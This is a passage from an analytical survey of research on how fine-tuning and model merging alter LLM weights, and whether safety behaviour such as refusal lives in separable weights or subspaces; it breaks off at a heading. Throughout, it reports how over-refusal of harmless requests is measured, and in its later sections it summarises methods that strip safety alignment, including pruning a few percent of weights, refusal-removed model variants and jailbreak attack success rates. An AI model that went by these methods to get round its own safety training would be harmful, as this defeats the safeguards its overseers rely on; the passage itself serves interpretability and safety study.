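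A count of sign conflicts can't detect this pattern because it treats each weight separately. It shows that two models' changes to a weight have opposite signs, but not whether either sign was working together with thousands of others. In *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that models could keep most of their performance after the signs of a random share of changes were reversed, if the other changes were enlarged to compensate. If all contributions are equal, reversing a random 10% leaves 80% of the total, and enlarging the other changes restores the rest. Scrambling all the signs reverses about half of them, so the contributions roughly cancel and enlarging them can't restore the total.

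Tang and colleagues also showed that a weight change can survive random damage and still be very fragile to targeted damage. They divided the entries of a task vector into two groups, multiplied one group by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, and rescaled the other to compensate.

| How they divided the entries | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 75–76% |
| Increases and decreases | 74–76% |
| By whether the entry times the loss gradient was positive or negative | 0–27% |

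In the last row, even a factor of 0.9 cut accuracy to 27%, and the other five factors left it at or near zero. The gradient gives the direction in which each entry affects the loss, so this division makes thousands of small errors add up instead of cancelling. Redundancy therefore wouldn't protect a value from an attacker who can compute gradients.

### A law for the damage

The same ratio determines how much of a change DARE can drop. The average squared error from dropping is (1 − p)/p times the sum of the squared contributions, which is also the average squared effect of the change with scrambled signs. Dividing by the squared effect of the real change gives Shiromani's formula:

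relative damage ≈ (1 − p) / (p × sign-structure ratio), where p is the share kept.

Damage is the divergence between the model after DARE and the fine-tuned model, as a percentage of the divergence between the fine-tuned model and its base. For the reward-trained version of OLMo-2-1B, the ratio is 474. Keeping a tenth of the change should cause damage of 0.9 / (0.1 × 474) = 1.9%, and Shiromani measured 2.0%. Keeping 1% should cause 21% damage, and Shiromani measured 22%.

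| Weight change | Sign-structure ratio | Predicted damage, 10% kept | Share to keep for 10% damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B Instruct, supervised fine-tuning | 3.5 | 257% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, all training after the base | 18.4 | 49% | 35% |
| OLMo-2-1B, reward training | 474 | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Tülu-3-8B, preference training | 9,844 | 0.09% | 0.1% |

In tests on six released weight changes, the formula was accurate to within about a factor of two when the predicted damage was below about 50%. Once the predicted damage passes about 100%, the formula is no longer accurate and DARE has failed.

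The first row seems to conflict with the original results, in which supervised changes survived having 90% of their entries dropped. Olmo 3's supervised training moved the weights much further than its later stages, and leverage falls with distance. Yu and colleagues used models whose weights had mostly changed by less than 0.002 each, so the sign-structure ratios were probably higher. Yu and colleagues also judged damage by task scores, which can stay high even when the predictions shift.

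### Changes that only look sparse

Some weight changes seem sparse even before anyone drops part of them. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after training. Reinforcement learning and preference training had changed only about 5% to 30% of the weights, while supervised fine-tuning had changed at least 85%. Preference training left 81% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-weight Tülu 3 model and 95% in the 70-billion-weight version. These figures alone don't show that the few weights that did change store the model's preferences.

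Much of this sparsity comes from rounding, which can also lower sign-conflict rates. In bf16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If a training step would change a weight of that size by 0.000005, the result rounds back to the original value. The same happens at the next step, so the weight never changes. The usual remedy is to keep a master copy of the weights in fp32, a more precise 32-bit format, where small steps accumulate.

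Shiromani trained a small Qwen model on the same data with and without a master copy of the weights. Without a master copy, 99% of the weights stayed frozen at the lowest learning rate, about 90% at the middle one and 36% to 46% at the highest. With a master copy, nearly every weight changed. Freezing also lowered leverage by a factor of 1.8 to 7.3 at the same distance from the starting model.

A master copy doesn't prevent rounding when the developer saves the finished model. Shiromani repeated OLMo-2-1B's preference training with a master copy and then rounded the result to bf16. About 48% of the weights returned to exactly their starting values, the same share as in the released model. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights received a nonzero gradient at each training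 step, yet after rounding about 99% had the same value as before the step. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also describes weight changes that are nearly dense in fp32 but about 99% sparse in bf16.

Bf16 values are closer together near zero, so an update too small to change a large weight can still change a small one. The weights that preference training changed may therefore be mostly ones that were already small. This could also explain why Mukherjee and colleagues found that runs with different random seeds changed many of the same weights (about 60% overlap, against 37% expected by chance). An unrelated training run from the same model might change many of them too.

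Rounding doesn't account for all of the concentration. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, ranked the weights of a 1.7-billion-weight model before training by how sensitive its predictions were to each one. The most sensitive 1% included 47% of the weights with the largest gradients. Training only the most sensitive 0.1% gave 85% of the improvement in mathematics that full training gave, and random sets of the same size did much worse. Adewuyi and colleagues found that random sets this small could roughly match full training, but they raised the learning rate to 1,000 times the usual value, which may explain some of the difference. Some weights are more useful for learning than others, but Zhang and colleagues note that more than one set may support learning. Their sensitivity measure depends only on the model and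 the prompts, not on what the training rewards, so a high score doesn't show that a weight is specific to mathematics or to any value.

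## Merging safety-trained models with other models

The merges described so far mostly combined one skill with another. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* is a case study of merging two safety behaviours that seem to belong together: refusing harmful requests and grading how harmful a request is. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B, a small chat model. They trained one to refuse harmful requests, using 262,000 examples, many of them attempts to trick a model into helping with harm. They trained the other to sort medical requests into four levels of harm, using about 9,000 examples. They then merged the two copies with equal weight, using four methods. One of these, SLERP, averages along an arc instead of a straight line, which made almost no difference here.

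| Gemma-3-1B | Correct harm grades | Attacks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to grade | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Merged by averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Merged by SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| Merged by TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| Merged by DARE and TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

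Refusal survived every merge and grading survived none, although the two task vectors were almost at right angles (cosine 0.011).

The evidence that the merged models can no longer recognise harm is weaker. Guessing among four grades would score about 25%, so a model that scores near zero is almost certainly not answering with a grade. The original model didn't answer with grades either, presumably because it hadn't been trained on the format. A merged model may be refusing the request instead of grading it. The grading model refused hardly any attacks, probably because it graded them instead. The two training runs taught incompatible replies to similar prompts. A model trained on both sets of data would show whether one network can learn when to give each reply, but the study doesn't include one.

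### How much size explains

The paper attributes the asymmetry to the difference in size between the two changes. In every layer, the refusal change was four to five times as long as the grading change, partly because the refusal run had about 29 times as many training steps.

Averaging two models puts the merged model halfway between them, equally far from both. If the refusal change is 4.5 times as long as the grading change and the two are at right angles, that distance is 2.3 times the length of the grading change but only about half the length of the refusal change. Merging therefore disturbs grading far more, relative to what each run learned.

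The refusal change also won 73.5% of sign conflicts, which its length alone could explain. If the entries of both vectors followed a bell curve, a vector four to five times as long as the other would have the larger entry in 84% to 87% of conflicts. Losing these conflicts also can't be the main reason grading collapsed, because plain averaging, which has no sign election, had already cut grading accuracy from 77% to 12.7%.

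To test the size explanation, the researchers retrained the refusal model on only 9,000 examples and repeated the merges. The share of weights that moved by more than 0.002 fell from 0.10% to 0.002%.

| | Correct grades, full data | Correct grades, matched data | Attacks refused, full data | Attacks refused, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal model alone | 0.8% | 0.4% | 88.0% | 77.0% |
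| Averaging | 12.7% | 10.5% | 81.1% | 58.8% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 0.4% | 82.2% | 69.2% |
| DARE and TIES | 0.8% | 20.0% | 85.3% | 29.2% |

If size were the main cause, grading should have recovered in the rerun, but it got slightly worse with averaging and TIES. It improved only in the merge that used DARE, where it was still worse than guessing and the refusal rate returned to the original model's level. The paper still presents the rerun as support for the size explanation, with the caveat that the new refusal model was also weaker on its own. It doesn't report the size of the new refusal change, so the refusal and grading changes might still be quite unequal.

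A cleaner test would scale both vectors to the same length before merging, which the paper leaves to future work. Zhu and colleagues recommend this scaling for any measurement of interference, along with a second pair of models for comparison. Another useful control would be to apply half of the grading change without the refusal change, because averaging halves both changes and nobody has checked whether half of the grading change is enough to produce grades.

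### Which attention heads the models need

The study also looked for the attention heads that each behaviour depends on. Attention heads are units that move information between positions in the text, and Gemma-3-1B has 104 of them. For each model, the study searched for the smallest set of heads that kept performance within 3% of its normal level when the output of every other head was replaced by its average.

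The grading model needed 76 heads and the refusal model 63, with 46 in common, which is the overlap expected between two random sets of those sizes (76 × 63 / 104). In the matched-data rerun, each model needed 62 heads and they shared 36, against 37 expected by chance. The overlap is therefore no evidence that refusal and grading tend to use the same heads, or that they tend to use different ones. The search also returned only one set per model, and other sets may work as well.

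After averaging, the merged model still needed 14 of the 17 heads that only the refusal model had needed, but just 13 of the 30 that only the grading model had needed. The loss of grading heads could be a result of the collapse in grading and not its cause, since a model that no longer grades doesn't need heads for grading. The DARE merge needed only 5 of the 17 refusal heads and still refused 85% of attacks. All the merged models kept between 49% and 65% of the heads that grading had depended on, yet none graded well. Knowing which heads a behaviour needs is evidently of little use for predicting whether it will survive a merge.

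### Dilution by an unrelated partner

The Gemma study did not include a control merge with a partner that has learned nothing. Zhou and Rodolà (2026) ran this control in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* for emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on narrow harmful data. They used LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. They merged each adapter with a partner scaled to the same length, so the results could not be due to a difference in size. The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained.

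| Partner's share of the merge | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, with a second misaligned adapter | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen, with a harmless adapter | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama, with a second misaligned adapter | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama, with a harmless adapter | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% |

The loss is far from proportional, since keeping half of the medical adapter's change leaves almost none of the broad misalignment. How the other model was trained seems to matter little unless its training produced the same trait. When a quarter of the merge was a harmless adapter, 51% of the misalignment remained in Qwen and 30% in Llama. When that quarter was a random vector, 38% remained in Qwen and 36% in Llama. A merge can therefore remove a value-like behaviour even if the other model has learned nothing that competes with it.

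The narrow harm survived merging better than the broad harm. With a harmless adapter at 40%, Qwen kept 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice but only 10% of its broad misalignment. Someone who merged a suspicious adapter into a harmless mixture and tested for general bad behaviour might find none, even though the bad medical advice persisted. Zhou and Rodolà attribute the different rates to how the network encodes the two behaviours. The different rates don't require the behaviours to be stored in separate weights, though, because a single change could produce both if the broad behaviour needed a stronger version of it.

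These results complicate an older warning. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2024 study by Hammoud and colleagues, subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", with showing that careless merging degrades a safety-trained model. Whether one bad model makes a merged model worse seems to depend on its share of the merge and on which bad behaviour people test for.

### Adding a skill to a safety-trained model

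Ma and colleagues built a benchmark, SkillSafe-Bench, to measure how adding a skill to a safety-trained model affects its safety. They made 120 merges from three chat models, two weight changes, four merging methods and five strengths. One weight change came from training on mathematics, and the other came from public versions of the models with refusal removed. Two automatic judges read the answers to 400 harmful requests. The table shows how often both judged an answer harmful when the merge used task arithmetic.

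| Model | Unmerged | Maths, λ = 0.2 | Maths, λ = 0.6 | Maths, λ = 1 | Refusal removed, λ = 0.2 | Refusal removed, λ = 0.6 | Refusal removed, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 17.5% | 10.0% | 10.7% | 26.8% | 46.0% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0% | 7.5% | 7.7% | 7.5% | 18.2% | 30.7% | 53.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3% | 51.5% | 65.0% | 65.2% | 50.7% | 59.0% | 65.2% |

The apparent safety gain from merging Qwen and Llama with a mathematics model is mostly a measurement error. Many of the answers behind the difference were responses to requests for copyrighted text. The judges flagged them as harmful, but the benchmark's official check found that they didn't reproduce the text. In Mistral, merging with a mathematics model damaged safety as much as removing refusal did.

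The four merging methods gave results within 3.5 percentage points of each other for every model, change and strength. Ma and colleagues conclude that the results depend on the weight change rather than the merging method. But each merge added only one weight change to the base, so TIES had no sign conflicts to resolve. At λ = 1, task arithmetic reproduces the fine-tuned model. The refusal-removed Qwen scored 61% by itself, and the full-strength merge scored 60%. The 120 merges are a good test of how safety changes as a chat model is moved toward a fine-tuned copy, but they don't show whether sign conflicts matter when two weight changes are combined.

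These results count against a simple version of shared storage. If learning mathematics used the weights that hold refusal, the same mathematics data should have damaged refusal in all three models, but it did so only in the one that already complied with nearly half of the requests. Overlap between weight changes would not have predicted this difference, because the mathematics change had the same overlap with the refusal-removal change (about 0.1%) in all three models.

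The content of the training data also matters. In Qwen, a coding change at λ = 0.6 left the rate of harmful answers at 24%, close to the original 20%, while training on general instructions, which were also harmless, raised it to 28%.

### Safety under attack

The 400 requests were blunt, and their wording was fixed. For 50 of them, Ma and colleagues also ran an automated search for added text that would make each model comply.

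| Model | Unmerged, fixed requests | Unmerged, under attack | With maths (λ = 0.6), fixed requests | With maths (λ = 0.6), under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 48% | 10% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 22% | 6% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 50% | 64% | 54% |

Qwen and Llama look equally safe on fixed requests, but attacks succeed much more often against Qwen. With only 50 requests, the margins of error for the two mathematics merges overlap. A second kind of attack, which rewords requests in well-known ways, showed a clearer difference. It succeeded against Qwen's mathematics merges 66% to 76% of the time and against Llama's 22% to 24%.

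Most of this weakness existed before merging. The rewording attack already worked on 76% of requests to the unmerged Qwen. Gemma-2-9B gave harmful answers to only 2% of fixed requests, both before and after the mathematics merge. The rewording attack succeeded against it 64% of the time before the merge and 60% after.

Refusing a blunt request and continuing to refuse under pressure are different behaviours, and most merging studies measure only the first. If a merged model still refuses blunt requests, its safety training may have survived in full, or it may never have worked on anything else. Capability tests have a similar limitation. Zhu and colleagues found that the share of coding problems a merged model solved was compatible with both no interference and moderate interference.

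### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Some researchers train separate models for separate values, then merge the models. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, used DPO to train copies of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and two combinations of these. They report that honesty training and harmlessness training weaken each other. Their harmlessness score averages a safety test (SaladBench) and a test of whether the model avoids refusing harmless requests (OR-Bench). Higher scores are better on every test in this table.

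| Model | Honesty | Safety | Avoiding needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 |
| Llama, honesty training | 54.7 | 92.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama, harmlessness training | 53.3 | 92.4 | 27.9 |
| Mistral, original | 62.2 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
| Mistral, honesty training | 65.2 | 84.0 | 60.8 |
| Mistral, harmlessness training | 59.0 | 85.4 | 69.5 |

Honesty training made both models safer, by almost as much as harmlessness training did, but it also made them less willing to answer harmless requests. This is likely because honesty data teach a model to decline when it is unsure, and the model then declines other requests too. At least half of the reported conflict is therefore a general increase in refusals. It appears as a loss of harmlessness because the harmlessness score averages the safety test with the test of answering harmless requests. Harmlessness training clearly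 reduced honesty in Mistral but had a negligible effect on it in Llama.

Yang and colleagues then merged the five models and compared the results with training one model on a mixture of the data. On Llama, the best merge used their method, RESM, which combines the strongest directions of each weight change. It improved on the original model by an average of 15.0% across the three values, compared with 10.2% for the best mixture. Most of this advantage comes from the refusal test, where RESM scored 69.3 and the mixture scored 50.1. RESM's safety score fell slightly, from 91.2 to 89.9. Without the refusal test, the average gains would be about 2.9% for RESM and 2.5% for the mixture.

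The two models also responded differently to merging. Most Llama merges were more honest than the model trained only for honesty, while every Mistral merge was less honest than the original. Resolving sign conflicts with TIES didn't reliably help. It gained 0.5% on Llama, where plain averaging gained 7.4%, and 1.0% on Mistral, where averaging gained almost nothing. If honesty and harmlessness had a fixed relationship in the weights of language models, the results would probably be more consistent.

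Helpfulness and harmlessness can also conflict within a single training run, without any merging. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) examines reward models, which score answers during preference training. Models trained on both aims together often did worse than those trained on only one.

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, tried to separate helpfulness from harmlessness. For each value, they trained one model on people's preferences and another on the same preferences reversed, then subtracted the second model's weights from the first's, which should cancel whatever the two runs had in common. They added the resulting helpfulness and harmlessness vectors to the base model and used GPT-4o to compare its answers with those of Safe-RLHF, which trains one model for both aims.

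| Model | Helpfulness, added vectors | Helpfulness, joint training | Harmlessness, added vectors | Harmlessness, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.64 | 5.36 | 7.89 | 7.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.09 | 5.94 | 8.04 | 8.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.97 | 3.40 | 7.36 | 8.47 |

Training helpfulness and harmlessness separately and then adding the vectors gave better results on both for the smallest model. With the other two, it gave a more helpful but less harmless model. The training methods also differ in other ways, but these results don't suggest that adding the vectors lowers performance more than the conflict between the two aims does.

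### Averaging away the cost of preference training

Merging models to combine values began with simple weight averaging. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) trained copies of one language model with different rewards, for example for complete and for factually accurate summaries, and averaged their weights in varying proportions. The averaged models covered nearly the same range of trade-offs as models trained separately on different mixtures of the rewards. On a measure of the shortfall from an ideal point, where lower is better, the averaged models scored 0.367 for news summaries and 1.176 for summaries of Reddit posts, compared with 0.340 and 1.186 for the jointly trained models. Song and Zheng describe a related method, Personalized Soups, that lets users set the proportions to suit their values.

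Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, used weight averaging to reduce a known side effect of preference training, the loss of older skills. As they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to be helpful and harmless, its reward rose but its reading comprehension and translation got worse. They tried several other remedies, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights and training only an adapter. Averaging the weights from before and after preference training gave nearly the best trade-off between reward and older skills.

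This can be explained without assuming that the values and the lost skills lie in different parts of the weight change. Suppose the skills are at their best before preference training and the reward is at its best after it, and each falls with the square of the distance from its own best point. A model that keeps 80% of the weight change then keeps 1 − 0.2² = 96% of the gain in reward and has only 0.8² = 64% of the damage to skills, even if every weight serves both.

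The same reasoning may explain why averaging helps when task training comes after safety training and makes the model less safe. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that merging the weights from before and after the task training reduces the loss of safety while improving performance on the task.

Lin and colleagues also averaged only the lowest third of the layers and left the rest as they were after preference training. Reward and skills both improved. The researchers suggest that low layers hold features useful for every task, such as good representations of words, and that averaging two versions gives the model a more varied set of features. If so, values and capabilities share these layers, and averaging them improves both.

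*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) averages chat models with their base models, which makes their confidence match their accuracy better. As the base model's share grew, safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, fell to the base model's level of roughly 43% to 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely moved, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen2.5-7B. The disposition changed while the knowledge stayed, but this only shows that chat training had added the disposition and hardly changed the knowledge. It doesn't show that a later change to the knowledge would leave the disposition intact.

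## The search for weights and subspaces that hold safety

A merge changes so many weights at once that it reveals little about which ones matter for safety. Some researchers have searched more directly, either by scoring each weight or by looking for a subspace, a small set of directions in which safety training changed the model.

### Scoring weights for safety

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave each weight in two Llama 2 chat models a safety score and a utility score. The safety score estimates how much the weight matters to refusing harmful requests, and the utility score estimates how much it matters to ordinary answers. Their main method multiplies the weight by the gradient of the loss on example answers and takes the absolute value, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight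 were set to zero. For example, if a weight is 0.5 and its gradient on a refusal is −0.2, setting it to zero would raise the loss by about 0.1, so its safety score is 0.1.

The weights with the highest safety scores were not specific to safety. Removing them from the 7-billion-weight model stopped it refusing, but also cut its average accuracy on six general tests from 0.58 to about 0.35. Guessing would score about 0.375, since three of the tests offer two options and three offer four. The overlap between safety and general ability is not surprising, because a model has to understand a request to refuse it and has to write a grammatical reply.

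Wei and colleagues therefore selected the weights with the highest safety scores and excluded any that also had the highest utility scores. Removing the selected weights, less than 3% of the total, made the model comply with nearly every harmful request in the test, while its accuracy stayed above 0.5. That limit is loose, since a model at 0.5 has lost about 40% of its original advantage over guessing. Removing directions in each layer's output, instead of single weights, was more selective. In one case the model complied with 71% of plain harmful requests and still had an accuracy of 0.58.

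In another of their tests, the activity of more than half of the model's 1,024 attention heads could distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But removing the most accurate heads stopped refusals less selectively than removing the weights found by set difference. Information about harm is present in much of the network, so finding it in one component is poor evidence that refusal depends on that component.

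When Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores, further fine-tuning could still remove refusal by changing other weights. The weights found by set difference are therefore not the only ones that matter for safety.

### Whether different data lead to the same weights

If a model has a safety region, a search should find the same region whichever harmful requests the researcher uses as examples. Li and colleagues call this convergent identifiability. Earlier work had mostly tested only their other two criteria, that changing the region affects safety and that it does not affect other abilities. Li and colleagues ran four published methods on ten safety datasets each and measured overlap by dividing the number of weights found with all ten datasets by the number found with at least one, so a perfectly stable region would score 1.

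| Method | What it selects | Overlap | Overlap without utility weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP (the score described above) | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda (weight size times input size) | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows and columns of weight matrices | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Entries of LoRA adapters | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |
| SafeLayer | Whole layers | Not reproduced | Not reproduced |

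These figures understate how much the regions have in common, because a weight counts as shared only if it appears in all ten. Suppose each region has 100 weights, of which 80 are common to all ten and 20 appear in no other region. The overlap is then 80 / (80 + 10 × 20) = 0.29, which is SNIP's lowest figure for Llama-2-7B-Chat, so regions with that overlap could share up to 80% of their weights. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have practically none in common.

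The fall in overlap after removing utility weights is stronger evidence against a safety region. In the Llama case, the overlap fell from 0.29 to 0.18. Deleting random weights from all ten regions would leave the overlap unchanged on average, because the shared part and the whole would shrink in the same proportion. The weights common to all the datasets were therefore disproportionately ones that also matter for ordinary answers, so much of the stability was not specific to safety. Wanda is probably the clearest example, because it multiplies a weight's size, which is the same for every dataset, by the typical size of its input, which may not vary much either.

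The lowest figure, NLSR's 0.01 on Mistral, should be read with more caution. NLSR selects the largest entries in the two thin matrices of a LoRA adapter. Different pairs of matrices can have the same product, so two runs might make similar changes to the model and still have different large entries.

Similar datasets led to similar regions. Nine of the ten datasets came from one source and covered nearly the same topics. When Li and colleagues applied SafeNeuron to a Llama 3 model and added the datasets one at a time, the ninth from this source lowered the overlap by only 3.3%, which made it look as though the search had converged. When they instead added the dataset from the other source last, the overlap fell by 23.7%. They also ran searches on datasets that each covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. The similarity of two datasets' topics correlated with the overlap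 of their regions at 0.51 to 0.77 for SNIP and Wanda, but at only 0.12 to 0.28 for SafeNeuron.

SafeLayer works in two stages, and only the first gave consistent results. The first stage compares a model's activity on pairs of requests to find the layers where harmful and harmless requests begin to produce different activity. Li and colleagues found this transition in the same middle layers with all ten datasets. The second stage strengthens or weakens a range of layers and counts needless refusals, such as declining to explain how to "kill" a computer process. The layer that gives the most refusals when the range is strengthened, or the fewest when it is weakened, should mark the region's upper edge. With Llama 2, the count peaked at several different layers, and the peaks moved when the questions changed. The evidence supports the claim that harmful requests become distinguishable at particular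 layers, but not that a block of layers holds safety.

Li and colleagues didn't test whether a region found with one dataset also controls safety on another. This matters because other work on fine-tuning suggests that many different small sets of weights can do the same job, so two searches might return different weights that work equally well.

### The weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested for this kind of agreement in behaviour. They looked for the weights a model needs to produce a harmful answer once its refusals have failed, and removed those instead of the weights behind refusal. Their score was signed, so they could select only weights that make harmful answers more likely. They then excluded from this set the weights most important for ordinary tasks.

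Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, greatly reduced harmful answers under eight kinds of attack. Removing weights found using only requests for malicious software also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. Removing random weights of similar size, or the next-highest-scoring weights, did not have this effect. These results come closer to showing a common region than Li and colleagues' do, though for a different behaviour. The weights for two kinds of harm also overlapped substantially with each other and almost not at all with the weights for trivia questions. The method may partly explain the low overlap with trivia, since subtracting the weights for ordinary tasks would remove many of those shared with trivia.

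The removal also lowered test scores, most of all on following instructions, and made the models refuse more harmless requests, including ordinary questions about money. The additional refusals don't explain the whole effect of the removal, because when Orgad and colleagues also disabled refusal, the models often answered harmful requests with incoherent text.

The researchers tried the same procedure on factual knowledge and found no comparable set of weights, so the method doesn't isolate a set of weights for everything it is applied to. Removing the weights for harmful answers mostly preserved the models' ability to refuse requests, explain why requests are harmful and detect harm, although the models sometimes refused to explain or classify a request until the researchers supplied the start of the answer. Removing the weights for refusal left the ability to give harmful answers intact.

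This separation seems to develop during training. In most of the base models, Orgad and colleagues couldn't reduce harmful answers without a matching loss of general ability, but in the chat versions they could. They also tested OLMo-3-7B at successive stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the apparent separation disappeared once they disabled refusal. It survived this test only from preference training onwards. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, showed no separation in the same test. This wasn't a controlled experiment, because the later versions had also had more training of other kinds. Still, it suggests that the way a model is trained can affect how separable a behaviour is, as it does for skills in merging.

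The removed weights are necessary for the behaviour in the model as it stands, but their small number doesn't show that they contain it. A model that keeps only these weights, with all others set to zero, doesn't work. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also largely restored the harmful answers, so most of the underlying knowledge must have remained after the weights were removed.

### Measuring a safety subspace

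Even if no weights are specific to safety, some directions might be. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's weights from the chat model's and ranked the output directions by how much of the change lay along them. They took the leading directions as a candidate safety subspace. They built a second candidate from base models they had fine-tuned on answers labelled safe.

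A projection splits any later weight change into a part along these directions and a part at right angles to them. Suppose a layer has two outputs, and alignment training mostly changed them along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A later fine-tuning run raises only the first output, so its change is (1, 0). The part along the alignment direction is 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48), and the remainder is (0.64, −0.48). Their squared lengths are 0.36 and 0.64, so 36% of the change's squared length, or energy, lies in the alignment direction.

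The second measure is the overlap between the leading directions of two weight changes. It is the sum of the squared cosines between the two sets of directions, divided by the number of directions in the smaller set, and it reaches 1 if one set contains the other. The overlap expected by chance is, on average, the size of the larger set divided by the number of dimensions, so two random sets of 200 directions in 2,000 dimensions would have an overlap of about 0.1.

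Ponkshe and colleagues used two random controls for the projections. In the first, they chose directions at random from all those in the alignment change, not just the leading ones. In the second, they took the leading directions of a random matrix. These controls are essential because keeping any half of a weight change preserves some of its effect.

### What the projections changed

In the first experiment, they fine-tuned each chat model on mathematics problems and, separately, on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each change that lay in the chosen directions. They measured mathematical ability by accuracy on GSM8K and harmfulness by having GPT-4o-mini score answers from 1 to 5. The table, calculated from their scores, shows how much of the full effect of fine-tuning remained when they kept half of the directions. The random columns use the random matrix.

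| Model | Mathematics, leading directions | Mathematics, random directions | Harm, leading directions | Harm, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 35% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 52% | 39% | 56% | 43% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 28% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 29% | 14% | 44% | 22% |
| Llama-2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 25% |

The leading directions of alignment training made both mathematical and harmful fine-tuning more effective than random directions did. All three sets of directions kept about the same amount of energy in both kinds of fine-tuning, so the leading directions' advantage did not come from holding more of the change. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model's behaviour is generally sensitive to changes in the leading directions, whatever the purpose of the training.

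The figures are consistent with a weaker form of the safety hypothesis, since the advantage over random directions averages about 23 percentage points for harm and 12 for mathematics. But accuracy isn't directly comparable with harm scores on a five-point scale. Fine-tuning also raised the largest Qwen model's mathematics score by only 7 points, so rounding alone could change that model's percentages considerably.

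The second experiment tested whether the harmful part of a mixed weight change can be removed. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on data that were 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers. For Llama-2 7B, this raised mathematics accuracy from 20% to 30% and the harm score from 1.74 to 3.08. They then deleted the part of the weight change that lay in the leading alignment directions. As they deleted more, mathematics accuracy and the harm score fell together. Deleting the leading directions lowered mathematics accuracy more than deleting random ones did, but reduced harm at about the same rate. If the leading directions had been specific to safety, deleting them should have reduced harm faster.

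Last, they compared the directions of the changes. Training on harmful answers undoes some of what alignment training does, so if safety had its own subspace, one would expect those two changes to have the most similar directions. They never did. The most similar pair was the mathematics and harmful changes or, with the models that the researchers had trained on safe answers, the mathematics and safety changes. All the pairs overlapped more than chance would predict.

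The comparison is somewhat uneven because the mathematics and harmful runs both started from the finished chat model and used the same training settings, while the alignment change started from the base model and came from the developer's much longer training. These differences could make the first two more alike regardless of their content. They don't explain why the researchers' own safety training overlapped more with mathematics than with harm, since both of those runs started from the safety-trained model.

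The main results also held for a Llama model trained for safety with DPO, and for a Qwen model when the researchers projected one layer at a time. In two Qwen models, general knowledge scores stayed steady and needless refusals remained rare, so the drops in harm did not come from the models losing general knowledge or refusing too often.

Still, the experiments had some limits:

- Their own safety training was weak. It lowered Llama-2 7B's harm score only from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas the official chat version scores 1.74. The directions it produced may describe answering questions in general more than safety.
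- The projections sort changes by their outputs and ignore their inputs. Two changes could write to the same outputs but respond to different requests, as refusal and mathematics might, and these projections couldn't tell them apart.
- The projections tested only the directions that alignment or safety training changed most. A small change in some other direction could still matter a great deal for safety.

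### The refusal direction

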